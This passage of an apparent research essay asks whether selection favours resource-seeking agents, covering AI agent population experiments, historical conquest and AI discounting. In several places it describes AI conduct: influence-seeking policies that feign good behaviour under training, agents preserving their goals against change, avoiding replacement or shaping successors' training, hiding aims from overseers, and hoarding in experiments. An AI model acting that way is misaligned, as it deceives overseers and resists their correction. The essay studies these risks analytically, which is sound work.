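A planning agent has a reason to prevent this, since it is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Gallow's model supports Bostrom here, but Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent might drop part of its goals if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth, or adopt a new final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Omohundro adds that a very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In both of Omohundro's cases, agents with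 more wealth or power can change the values of agents with less. Resource-seekers might therefore spread their values by paying others to adopt them, as well as by outgrowing everyone else.

### When the process does not run

An overseer can stop the process by making the resources each agent receives independent of what it acquires. Suppose one company owns all 1,000 agents, takes everything they earn and gives each the same computing budget every month. The hoarder still seeks more, but its share stays at a thousandth. Many present-day agents are in a somewhat similar position, since an agent that can't own anything has nothing to reinvest. *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with language-model agents that run on limited budgets, points out that an agent can't obtain an identity or a wallet on its own, so humans partly have to stand in for it.

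The process also stalls if successors don't inherit the tendency to acquire resources. Suppose each agent in the table hands its resources to a successor every 25 years, and the successor draws a new goal from the original mix. The pi-computing agents and the hoarder together go from 10% of resources to 21% over 25 years. At the handover, the expected share held by agents with those goals falls back to 10%, and the cycle starts again.

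Which traits a new AI system inherits depends on how developers make it. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats selection as acting on whole trained models and their lineages. Developers produce successors by adjusting an existing model, training a new model to imitate an old one, or training the next generation. A tendency to acquire resources would have to survive each of these steps to build up over time.

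Returns that fall as an individual agent grows can limit concentration. If no agent can manage more than 100 units and any excess is wasted, the hoarder reaches the limit after 92 years and the comfort-seekers after 184. From then on, the 300 comfort-seekers hold 74% of all resources because there are more of them, while the hoarder holds about 0.25%. In Becker's model, by contrast, falling returns increase concentration because they apply to the whole economy and not to each agent separately. The size limit doesn't prevent concentration if a large agent can divide into copies that each stay below it.

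### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues that selection would favour AI agents that acquire resources. An agent with more resources and influence is better at achieving its creator's goals, so people are more likely to adopt it. It may also be able to persuade or pressure them to keep using it. When people adopt an agent because it is more useful, they get what they want, at least for a while, so their choices can spread resource-seeking without any mistake on their part.

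In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how the process could begin in training. Developers search through a huge number of policies, which are ways for a system to decide what to do, and keep those that score well. Once policies understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well is a good way to get influence.

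Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking policies, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. Many goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the goal developers intend is a narrow target. One reason for hope is that training changes policies gradually, so it might produce a policy that does roughly the right thing before any policy is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score.

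This account combines the two routes. An influence-seeking policy calculates that performing well will gain it influence, and training keeps the policy because it performs well, regardless of why it does so. An overseer can't stop this selection just by rewarding good behaviour, because if developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeking system.

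*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* would classify the training stage differently, because it treats changes within one training run as a model's development, not as selection in a population. This difference affects which equations apply more than it affects the danger. Christiano says his concern is the same whether trial and error happens inside a computer or across an economy.

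### Experiments with populations of AI agents

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put language-model agents under pressure to gather resources. None was designed to measure whether agents that acquire and reinvest more gain a growing share of resources over many generations.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) comes closest. Each run starts with 20 agents, whose instructions are altered copies of a prompt for an assistant that answers arithmetic questions. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it, with instructions adapted from those of a parent picked at random from the five most profitable agents. In a neutral condition, the parent can be any agent, which shows how much the instructions change without selection. The paper reports that the agents developed undesirable traits that the market didn't directly reward.

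This supports the general idea that selection can produce behaviour nobody asked for. However, the design gives little advantage to unlimited acquisition. The five most profitable agents are equally likely to become parents, so an agent already in the top five gains no extra descendants by earning ten times as much, whereas in the random-goals model every extra unit adds to future growth.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a population of 512 users who choose AI assistants and give them a general direction. Less successful users tend to copy more successful ones, so success brings imitators rather than resources. The assistants play in groups of 4 or 64, in games that include sharing a common pool of resources. Over 2,000 generations, the population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix of strategies rather than settling on one, partly because random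 changes keep adding variety.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) studies agents of different moral types, and two of the initial eight are selfish. An agent needs at least 12 health points to reproduce, loses 10 when it does, and can hold at most 40. Even an agent with a full store can therefore reproduce only three times before it has to gather more, which limits what it can gain by hoarding. Lo and Zhao simulate six equally common AI types, ranging from fully aligned to not aligned at all, over 200 generations. Those types are numbers in an equation, so the simulation can show how selection would affect them but not whether real AI agents would behave that way.

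Other experiments suggest that language models may be resource-seeking before selection starts. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents gathered energy in a simulated world and reproduced without being told to. When resources were plentiful, their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Some reproduced as soon as they could, while others built up energy first. The six agents in *OpenLife* stop operating when their budgets run out, and they responded by saving and waiting.

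*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports hoarding by agents that received no behavioural instructions, and attributes it to what the underlying model learned from human text. The paper also reports that attacks on other agents disappeared when every agent survived but only some reproduced.

This makes the population route harder to test, because hoarding at the end of an experiment may be no greater than it was at the start. A convincing test would need agents that differ in how much they reinvest, pass that difference on to their copies, and are copied more when they have more resources. It would also need a comparison group in which parents are chosen at random, as in the simulated market.

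### Whether planning agents could prevent it

Planning can make selection more effective, because agents that protect their goals from change may meet the inheritance condition better than human families do.

But planning can also reduce the differences in behaviour that selection acts on. If the pi-computing agents foresee that the hoarder will overtake them, they can start reinvesting everything too. Their share then stops falling, but they have to put off computing digits for as long as the hoarder keeps growing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares how quickly Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution remove behaviour that slows a population's growth. Agents that use foresight to copy the fastest growers would speed the spread of the behaviour that selection favours, even while keeping their own final values.

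The others could instead hold the hoarder back with a 10% tax on its return, which would cut its growth to 4.5%, the same as theirs. Even after 500 years without the tax, they would still hold 89% of all resources. They would probably have to impose the tax by force. Carlsmith notes that coordination can stop a wasteful race between agents that want resources for some further purpose, but not a race against locusts, which have no other use for the resources they would save.

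The hardest part may be knowing which agents to tax. An agent that reinvests 90% of its return looks much like one that reinvests all of it, especially if the hoarder diverts a little to other uses to avoid suspicion. Bostrom suggests that agents able to show one another their goals could make binding commitments, which would help those willing to be inspected. Christiano is more worried about agents that hide their aims. Suppressing them requires some advantage over them in understanding, so if AI systems become more sophisticated than humans, humans will have to automate the suppression. The automated suppressors would then be under the same pressure towards influence-seeking.

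A tax on all large holdings avoids the need to judge motives. It would still require someone to find the holdings and enforce the tax everywhere, because an agent that escaped it could outgrow those that paid.

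## Whether expansionist states outcompeted restrained ones

For most of history, states have competed with no higher authority to tax or cap what they held. If selection favours expansionist values anywhere, it should show up in the record of wars and conquests. The fact that a handful of conquering powers ruled most of the world in 1900 doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves out the conquerors who failed. It is also easy to call Rome or Britain expansionist just because they grew large, but that makes the claim that expansionist states grow large true by definition.

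A fair test would count how many restrained and how many expansionist societies disappeared. It would also measure expansionism before the outcome is known, perhaps by how often a state starts wars or what share of its revenue it spends on offensive forces. And it would track each conqueror's successors, because a state hasn't spread its expansionist values if its successors give up conquest. No study discussed here meets all three requirements.

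In individual cases, restraint can be fatal. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, had lived for centuries under a customary law against killing, protected by their distance from other peoples. They kept to that law when about 900 Māori arrived by ship in 1835. The newcomers killed some and enslaved the rest, and the Moriori population fell from about 1,700 to about 100 by 1862. Restraint became a fatal disadvantage for the Moriori only once others could reach them.

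### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming is the largest case of one way of life displacing another. According to Assadi, foragers who lost land to farmers moved away, died or took up farming. Selection on values works differently in the third case, because a forager who takes up farming may keep most of his values.

In Europe, farming spread largely because farmers moved. In *Early farmers from across Europe directly descended from Neolithic Aegeans*, Hofmanová, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) compared ancient DNA and traced early European farmers to the Aegean. Farming families carried their habits with them, which meets the inheritance condition better than imitation would. But the DNA can't show whether they wanted land more than foragers did.

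States then had a similar advantage over other farmers. *Spread of the cycles*, a review of long-run feedbacks between societies and their environments, cites an estimate that agricultural states had three times the population density of farming regions without states. More people and larger harvests could support larger armies, which gave neighbours a reason to organise too.

### War and the size of states

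*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) simulates warfare between societies from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE on a map of Africa and Eurasia divided into squares 100 km across. Farming communities fight their neighbours, and the winner annexes the loser's square and may impose its own culture there. Some communities have institutions that help a large group stay together but are burdensome to maintain. These institutions tend to die out in peacetime, but they help states win wars. Military technology such as chariots and cavalry spreads outward from the steppe and makes war more intense, while mountains make defence easier.

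The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared. Without the spread of military technology, it accounted for only 16%. This is good evidence that war helped to determine where large states formed. However, every farming community in the model attacks its neighbours by default. Communities vary in how well they hold together but are all equally inclined to expand, so the model can't select for the wish to expand.

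A later statistical test used historical data instead of a simulation. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) analysed 373 societies from 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, using Seshat, a database of past societies. They tested more than 100,000 combinations of 17 factors to find which ones in one century predicted a society's size, levels of hierarchy and sophistication of government in the next.

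Explanations based on farming and war performed best. The most consistent predictor was the arrival of iron weapons and cavalry, followed by a broader measure of military technology and by how productive a society's farming was and how long it had farmed. Explanations based on public works, trade and other services that states provide did much worse. On the score the researchers used to compare models, a gap of 10 points leaves the worse model with essentially no support, and the gaps here ranged from 23 to 63.

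The best models account for roughly 90% of the variation, but that figure overstates how much they explain, because a society that is large in one century is usually still large in the next. Without the terms for a society's own past, the models account for 58% to 71%. There is also little independent confirmation. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and quantitative history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat.

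A separate spatial test supports the finding about war. In *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) found that large societies in Africa and Eurasia were more common where farming was older and in places closer to the steppe. They used closeness to the steppe as a proxy for intense warfare. They found no sign that large societies were more common where land had more natural potential for farming.

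### A ceiling on size

The equation fitted to the Seshat data also bears on whether conquest compounds as savings do. It predicts a society's scale a century ahead:

next scale = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement, and each extra unit is a tenfold increase. Yield is in tons per hectare. The last term ranges from 0, before iron and cavalry, to 2, after both have arrived.

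The squared term slows growth as a society gets bigger. If a society has farmed for 5,000 years and harvests one ton per hectare, and both numbers stay fixed, its scale settles at about 4.8 without iron and cavalry. With them it settles at about 6.1, which means a society roughly twenty times as large. More than half of that increase comes in the first three centuries. These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

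In the growth formula for thrifty investors, a lead keeps widening for as long as the difference in saving lasts, but here a society grows towards a limit set by its technology. The largest empires follow this pattern. Turchin and colleagues report that they passed 3 million square kilometres after cavalry spread, then fluctuated around that size for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder. Expansionist states can still replace restrained ones while staying below such a limit, but the limit makes it harder for a single early conqueror to end up with everything.

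Conquest did not reliably lead to better weapons either. *Rise of the war machines*, which also uses Seshat, finds that military technology advanced with world population, links between regions, and the arrival of iron and horse riding. A state's own population, territory and quality of government played no major role. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea were the first to fight on horseback, and empires such as China then had to work hard to get horses. According to the 2022 study, four or more chiefdoms ruled Hawaii before Captain Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Very soon after Western weapons became available, Kamehameha I, the ruler of one chiefdom, used them to unify all the islands.

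None of this evidence measures values. The Seshat variable for military technology counts armour and defences as well as weapons, and a state that fears attack may acquire as much armour as one that wants to expand.

### How fast groups replaced one another in New Guinea

Small societies, unlike empires, have left counts of the groups that died out. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson collected records of how often groups in New Guinea went extinct in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995). Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* summarises the rates as between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups per 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, a highland people, 18% of clans disappeared each generation, and one anthropologist estimated that 35% of men died of causes related to war.

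If a sixth of restrained clans disappear each generation, no expansionist clans do, and the surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers, the ratio of expansionist to restrained clans rises by a fifth per generation. Expansionists then go from 10% of clans to 90% in about 600 years. Soltis and colleagues estimated that a single trait that benefits the group would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. They concluded that group extinction is too slow to explain many of the cultural changes in the historical record.

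That is also the best case for selection. If aggressive clans die out as often as peaceful ones, the mix of values won't change, however high the extinction rate is. And a clan can go extinct while most of its members survive. The losers usually scatter and join relatives in other clans, and they may bring their old habits with them.

Turchin adds that nearly all of this fighting was among groups that shared a language. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which means whole peoples rarely replaced one another. Mountains and thick forest kept wars small. On the open steppe, by contrast, Iranian, Turkic and Mongolic speakers each spread across thousands of kilometres. So a very violent place can produce little selection between cultures if nobody can conquer far from home.

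### Conquerors who overreached

The political scientist Jack Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that industrial great powers often expanded past the point where it served them. Some provoked a coalition too strong to beat, and others kept taking territory that cost more than it returned. Germany and Japan are his worst cases. He attributes this overexpansion to domestic politics. Groups such as the army, the navy and the colonial lobby each gain a great deal from expansion, while the burden is spread across everyone else. These groups support one another's projects and win public backing by claiming that attack is easy and that conquest makes the country safer.

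If Snyder is right, selection within a state can favour expansionists while selection between states works against them. A general who favours war may rise quickly in a state that war then ruins. Snyder studied only five great powers, so his cases can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a state can strongly want territory for reasons unrelated to success.

Empires don't last long. Samuel Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, found that the lifetimes of 41 empires fit a constant risk of collapse, regardless of age, with an average life of about 220 years. At that rate, about one in a hundred would survive for a thousand years. If collapse always meant losing everything, the surviving expansionist states would have to double their holdings about every 150 years to keep the group's total from shrinking.

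But when an expansionist state collapses, its territory often passes to other expansionists, as Alexander's did to his generals. A milder successor can also inherit what a conqueror built. Qin, the most aggressive of ancient China's seven warring states, had conquered the other six by 221 BCE and fell 15 years later. The Han dynasty took over much of its administration, ruled less harshly and lasted about four centuries. Qin's methods of registering and taxing people long outlasted its ruling house.

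Qin also counts against the idea that coalitions stop conquerors. European coalitions did defeat Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. But *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) examined eight cases beyond modern Europe and found that resistance to a rising power often failed, because its neighbours waited for someone else to resist or joined the winner.

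Small states that outlasted empires are weaker evidence that restraint helps states survive than they seem, because nearly all states like them disappeared. San Marino has survived since the Middle Ages, and Switzerland has stayed out of foreign wars for two centuries. But the historian Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Many of those that vanished had also tried to conquer their neighbours, so Tilly's count is better evidence that small size was a disadvantage than that restraint was.

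### Ming China's ships

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming court sent seven large fleets across the Indian Ocean under Admiral Zheng He, and then stopped. Europeans reached the same waters by 1498 and went on to build overseas empires. Many writers treat this as the standard example of a restrained power losing to expansionist ones.

The fleets were not much like the European ones, though. They carried envoys, gifts and troops to win recognition for the emperor, and they founded no settler colonies. The Ming court was not restrained on land, either. It annexed Vietnam in 1407 and lost it twenty years later, and in 1449 the Mongols captured an emperor who had marched out against them. Giving up the voyages saved money for the northern frontier, where the danger was real. The dynasty lasted until 1644, longer than the average empire in Arbesman's study. It fell to rebels at home and Manchu armies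 from the north, which a fleet in the Indian Ocean would have done little to stop.

The better lesson is that exploration was easier to stop where one government ruled. One court ended China's voyages, but when Portugal turned Columbus down, he found backing in Castile. *Spread of the cycles* traces this difference to geography: northern China had a core of highly productive farmland from which one state could rule, while barriers divided Europe's good land. Ming restraint held within China because China had one government, but it did not restrain other states. Leaving the oceans to others may have greatly harmed China over the following centuries, but the harm fell on a later dynasty, the Qing, who were among the great land conquerors of their age.

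### Conquest since 1945

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) comes closer to a fair test than most histories, because it follows every recognised state from 1816 and records which ones disappeared. Roughly a third did, most of them through violence. Buffer states, which lay between two rivals that each feared the other would take them first, were at greatest risk. This suggests that location mattered more than a state's ambitions, although her data don't cover societies that no great power recognised.

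Violent state death nearly stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this to a norm against conquest that the United States backed. Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990 is the only attempt by one UN member to absorb all of another, and a coalition reversed it within months. UN membership grew from 51 to 193, largely because colonial empires broke up.

Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) shows that smaller conquests continued. Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small piece and tried to avoid a war over it. They tend to choose places with few people and no garrison. Expansionist aims may therefore have changed less than methods.

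Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 was partly in this style, since it met almost no armed resistance, though Crimea was populated and garrisoned. Russia returned to the older pattern in 2022, when it invaded Ukraine, marched on the capital, and later declared four more regions annexed without fully controlling them. In 2023 Azerbaijan took back Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway territory that no UN member recognised as a state. These events make it hard to say that large wars of conquest are over. But they don't overturn Fazal's finding, because as of 2026 no UN member has permanently disappeared through conquest.

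Eighty years is short compared with the timescales calculated from New Guinea. It is long enough to show that selection by conquest can be stopped, but not that it will stay stopped. Nobody can be sure whether nuclear weapons, American power or the norm against conquest was responsible, because all three arrived at about the same time.

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that conquering a modern industrial economy can be profitable. This challenges the common explanation that conquest stopped because modern wealth lies in skills and trade, which a conqueror can't carry away. The book examines occupied industrial economies, including Western Europe under Nazi Germany, Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union, and Japan's empire in Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria. Ruthless occupiers extracted a great deal at modest cost because modern societies were rich, and their railways, police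 and records made them easier to control. France did worse in the Ruhr in 1923, where it was less willing to use force.

This is strong evidence that an industrial economy has value to its conqueror, but weaker evidence that conquest benefits the conqueror overall. The profit from an occupation doesn't include losses from the war that began it or from the enemies it creates. Germany took huge sums from France but had lost the war and its conquests by 1945. Liberman's and Snyder's findings are consistent if conquest yields real gains but a coalition against the conqueror usually wipes them out. Where no such coalition forms, as in Qin's case, one conquest can add to the resources for the next.

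### What was selected

There is much stronger evidence that competition favoured states able to organise, tax and adopt new weapons than that it favoured states that wanted to expand. In the 2013 simulation, the traits that spread were institutions that hold a large group together. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* notes that many societies shrank because they never developed institutions to control a larger area, although complexity has grown more often than it has declined. In the Seshat study, the size of a society's territory in one century didn't help to predict its hierarchy or government in the next.

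States' capacity is hard to separate from their ambition, because they often built tax offices to pay for wars. A well-organised state that never expanded might survive without increasing its share of the world's land, so some willingness to take territory must have contributed to the share that large states held. It is doubtful whether that willingness reflected a lasting difference in values.

States can copy a successful rival's methods without adopting its goals. Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) point out, in a commentary on cultural group selection, that less successful groups typically adopt only some of a successful group's traits. In the late 19th century, Japan adopted Western-style armies, taxes and industry to avoid being conquered, and then built an empire of its own. After their defeat and occupation in 1945, Japan and Germany both gave up expansion but kept their industry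 and tax systems. Their attitudes to conquest changed within a generation.

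## Whether AI agents would be more patient than humans

How patiently an AI agent acts depends partly on how long it expects its aims to last. Human societies can change their aims within a generation, as Germany and Japan did after the Second World War. An AI agent might keep its aims for centuries, because computer files don't age, or its developers might replace it within a year with one that has different aims.

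An agent can discount the future because it simply prefers enjoying things sooner, or because it may not be there to benefit later. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, add a third source, a standard that moves while the agent waits. In a growing population, for example, each later birth is a smaller share of the total. The three parts add up:

discount rate = pure preference + risk of losing the benefit + growth of the standard

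An agent should wait for as long as the reward grows faster than this total. Suppose a tree adds the same amount of timber every year, so that its percentage growth falls as it gets bigger. An owner who discounts at 5% a year should fell it after 20 years, when its growth has slowed to 5% a year. If an owner fells it earlier, an observer can't tell whether he is more impatient or expects a fire.

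### Sources of impatience an AI may lack

Humans age, die within a century and pass only half of their genes to each child. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson repeats Rogers's argument that this halving leads parents to discount the future by a factor of two per generation, or about 2.4% a year. By the same reasoning, an agent that makes exact copies of itself would not discount the future for this reason, because its copies have the same goals. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will take much longer views than we do.

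A reader of the first post objects that ageing explains most discounting, because parents give to their children instead of their future selves, who will be old. The objection seems right, but it strengthens the case for patient AI, since software needn't age. If an agent will be just as capable in 30 years, it can save resources for its future self and avoid the loss from passing them to imperfect heirs.

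Even if AI agents copy themselves exactly, selection isn't guaranteed to favour patience. In Hansson and Stuart's model, where children are exact copies of their parents, selection favours a discount rate equal to the population growth rate. If AI agents doubled in number every year, that rate would be about 69% a year, continuously compounded. Selection would favour very low discount rates only after growth had slowed.

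Removing death may also do little to reduce impatience. Tannira and Bettencourt cite findings that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those measured in humans and animals. Most measured impatience must then have another source, and an AI trained on human writing might pick up that impatience.

Hanson himself describes a similar puzzle. Nations, religions and firms don't age as people do or pass on only half their genes, yet they don't save enough to bring financial returns down to the rate of economic growth. He considers three explanations: genes still control culture, people reason badly about the distant future, or cultures haven't yet learned to make long-term plans that they can trust people to carry out. He leans towards the third, and suggests that groups put their effort into winning converts, raising children and fighting wars partly because managers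 find those gains harder to steal than money. An AI manager with stable goals might solve the problem that defeated many waqf founders, but only if founders could check that its goals were stable.

Longer time horizons would also make agents want more resources. Hanson points out that people can ignore work and even food if they care only about the next 24 hours, but not if they care about the next decade. A small disadvantage against rivals matters more to an agent with a longer horizon.

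### Replacement by a newer model

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being replaced each year, and all its plans fail when that happens. Its chance of lasting t years is 0.5 to the power t, or about exp(−0.69t), so the risk of replacement adds about 69 percentage points to its yearly discount rate. Even an agent with no pure preference for the present would act far more impatiently than nearly any human. If it also discounted at 5%, it should cut down the tree after 16 months instead of 20 years.

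Replacement matters much less if the successor shares the agent's goals and receives its resources. The table assumes that replacements happen at a constant rate and that each successor keeps either all of the agent's goals or none.

| Chance that a successor keeps the goals | Added to the yearly discount rate | Present value of 100 units in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 3 |
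| 90% | 0.07 | 50 |
| 99% | 0.007 | 93 |
| 100% | 0 | 100 |

The second row resembles Rogers's case of half-shared genes. But a human generation lasts about 29 years, while the agent here is replaced about every 17 months on average. Replacement would reduce the agent's patience less than half-shared genes reduce a human parent's only if each successor had about a 97% chance of keeping the agent's goals.

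Unreliable successors also weaken selection directly. If one successor in ten loses the original goals but keeps the resources, about 7% of the lineage's wealth passes to agents with other goals each year. The earlier formula for unreliable heirs implies that the lineage must then outgrow its rivals by more than seven percentage points a year to hold any lasting share.

An agent may be able to reduce this risk by avoiding replacement, influencing its successor's training or committing resources now to something that would outlast it. The less it discounts the future for other reasons, the more it could gain from doing so.

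### Training and speed

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Tannira and Bettencourt note that developers deliberately make such systems impatient by giving each future step less weight than the one before. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward loses half its weight every 69 steps. That is just over a minute if a step takes a second, and about ten weeks if it takes a day.

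This doesn't mean the trained system will discount calendar years at the same rate. A habit of conserving resources can earn reward on a short task and carry over to a long one. But training that never rewards results ten years away gives the system no direct reason to care about them. Commercial pressure may lengthen horizons anyway. Tannira and Bettencourt say that longer context windows, which let a model process more text at once, effectively reduce discounting and can greatly improve performance on complex tasks.

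An AI that runs faster than a human mind could be less patient per calendar year. If it runs 1,000 times as fast and discounts by 1% for each year it experiences, it values a benefit one calendar year away at about 1/22,000 of the same benefit today. To match a human who discounts at 3% a year, it would have to discount by only 0.003% per experienced year. However, an agent that wants more hospitals in the world has no reason to discount by experienced time, and an agent that does could pause itself while it waited.

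### What language models choose

Researchers usually measure a language model's patience by offering it a smaller sum of money soon or a larger one later. Older results made the models look very impatient. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted later rewards more steeply than humans, over delays from one month to 50 years. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that a GPT model was less patient when prompted in languages with strong grammatical marking of the future than in those with weak marking.

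Newer results mostly show more patience. *EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The yearly interest rate that best fitted their choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a test of six of the models with 36 different names for the user, the choice of model explained 98% of the variation, and the name had no significant effect.

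*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 27-choice questionnaire and found that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than humans. Converting the results to a common measure shows that they depend heavily on the test.

| Test | Value now of $100 in a year |
|---|---|
| *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, languages with strong future marking | $31 to $34 |
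| *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, languages with weak future marking | $34 to $37 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, humans | $17 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, language models | $39 to $63 |
| *EconEvals*, 16 models | $90 to $96 |

The conversion for Rios-Sialer and colleagues is rough because it assumes that their discount rates are daily and that discounting is *hyperbolic*, meaning the rate falls as the delay grows. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely and fitted larger models better than smaller ones. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can give the distant future considerable weight and still be very impatient about the next month.

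Models' answers also change with their instructions. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told the models to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini shifted their choices about as much as the test allowed. Some others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future.

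DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini also chose later rewards more often in the role of a finance minister and sooner rewards more often in a disaster. They tended to choose later rewards when told to act as an AI, which may reflect what people have written about AI. Telling the models that they lived in Iran, the United States or Europe made no clear difference.

Some models choose too inconsistently to have a clear discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't become steadily more willing to wait as the reward rose or the delay shortened. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, sometimes with a deadline that only the earlier payment could meet. In those cases, the small model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, chose the later payment about half the time even though it would miss the deadline,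 and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Only frontier models, such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Even among these, the smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

Newer models are more consistent, so the *EconEvals* rates are probably the most meaningful, but they may not measure patience. Anyone who can borrow and lend has reason to discount money at the market interest rate. A model that turns down $103 next year because a bank account would pay more is therefore giving sound financial advice. A test of a model's own patience would have to offer something it wants and can't borrow.

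### From answers to long tasks

There is little evidence that these choices predict how an agent behaves over weeks or months. The money is imaginary, and the model doesn't have to wait for it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that language models' stated preferences often differ from their behavior, and that the size of the gap depends on how researchers ask. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) says such gaps are to be expected because models learn from human text, which is inconsistent.

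*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to testing behaviour, because its 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. They picked the short version more often when a task was tedious than when it was creative. This shows that they respond to the kind of work, but it doesn't show how they would trade a benefit this year against one in ten years.

*EconEvals* leaves open whether its interest rates apply in other settings, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave agents that act over many steps to future work. A better test would give agents a budget for several months, pay interest on whatever they didn't spend and measure how much they saved. It would also vary how likely the agents were to be replaced, to separate pure time preference from the expectation of losing the money.

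### Interest rates when AI speeds up growth

Rapid growth could change what patience earns. The earlier consumption rule can be rearranged to give the interest rate:

interest rate = discount rate + curvature × growth rate of consumption

With a discount rate of 1% and a utility curvature of 1, the interest rate is 3% if consumption grows at 2% a year and 31% if it grows at 30%. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against that wealth now, so lenders can charge more. A 10% yearly risk of extinction would add about 10.5 percentage points to the interest rate, because it gives people less reason to save.

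Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that either prospect should therefore affect interest rates before the technology arrives. In the essay that became this paper, they noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

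*Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains the same logic and applies it even to assets with no direct link to AI, such as US Treasury bonds. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that economic growth "is not really one thing". The argument assumes that an extra dollar will be worth much less to people once they are richer. But if AI brings new things to buy, such as cures for diseases that can't be treated today, that dollar may still be worth a lot, and people have less reason to spend early.

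Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) gives a different reason for high interest rates. In its model, AI takes over human work, and each household's share of the AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households therefore compete for wealth for more than its ordinary return. Under the baseline assumptions, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Households that were patient before the technology arrived would then gain a lasting advantage, even if they stopped being patient immediately afterwards.

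High returns may not always speed up selection. In the first example of a thrifty group, everyone reinvested a fixed fraction of their return, so raising the return from 5% to 30% would cut the time the group needs to own 99% of all resources from 460 years to about 77. But agents with log utility consume a fixed fraction of their wealth. If two of them discount at 3% and 5%, their wealth grows at 2% and 0% when the return is 5%, and at 27% and 25% when it is 30%. The patient agent gets rich much sooner at the higher return, but its share of their combined wealth rises no faster.

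A 30% return isn't enough to make an agent save if it expects a 50% chance each year of being replaced by a successor that doesn't share its goals. The expected loss is more than twice the return. Fear of extinction can discourage saving in the same way, but if extinction doesn't come, only the agents that saved anyway will have wealth.

### The patience of the owner

An AI system's own discount rate may not matter when it manages someone else's money, because it can apply the owner's rate instead. When *EconEvals* told models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply, 15 models made the right choice at least 94% of the time. A firm that cares only about this quarter's profit can therefore use a patient model to pursue that profit.

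Developers can also change a model's patience by altering its internal activity as it runs. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B and raised its odds of choosing a long-term answer about 3.4-fold. They could also shift it towards short-term answers.

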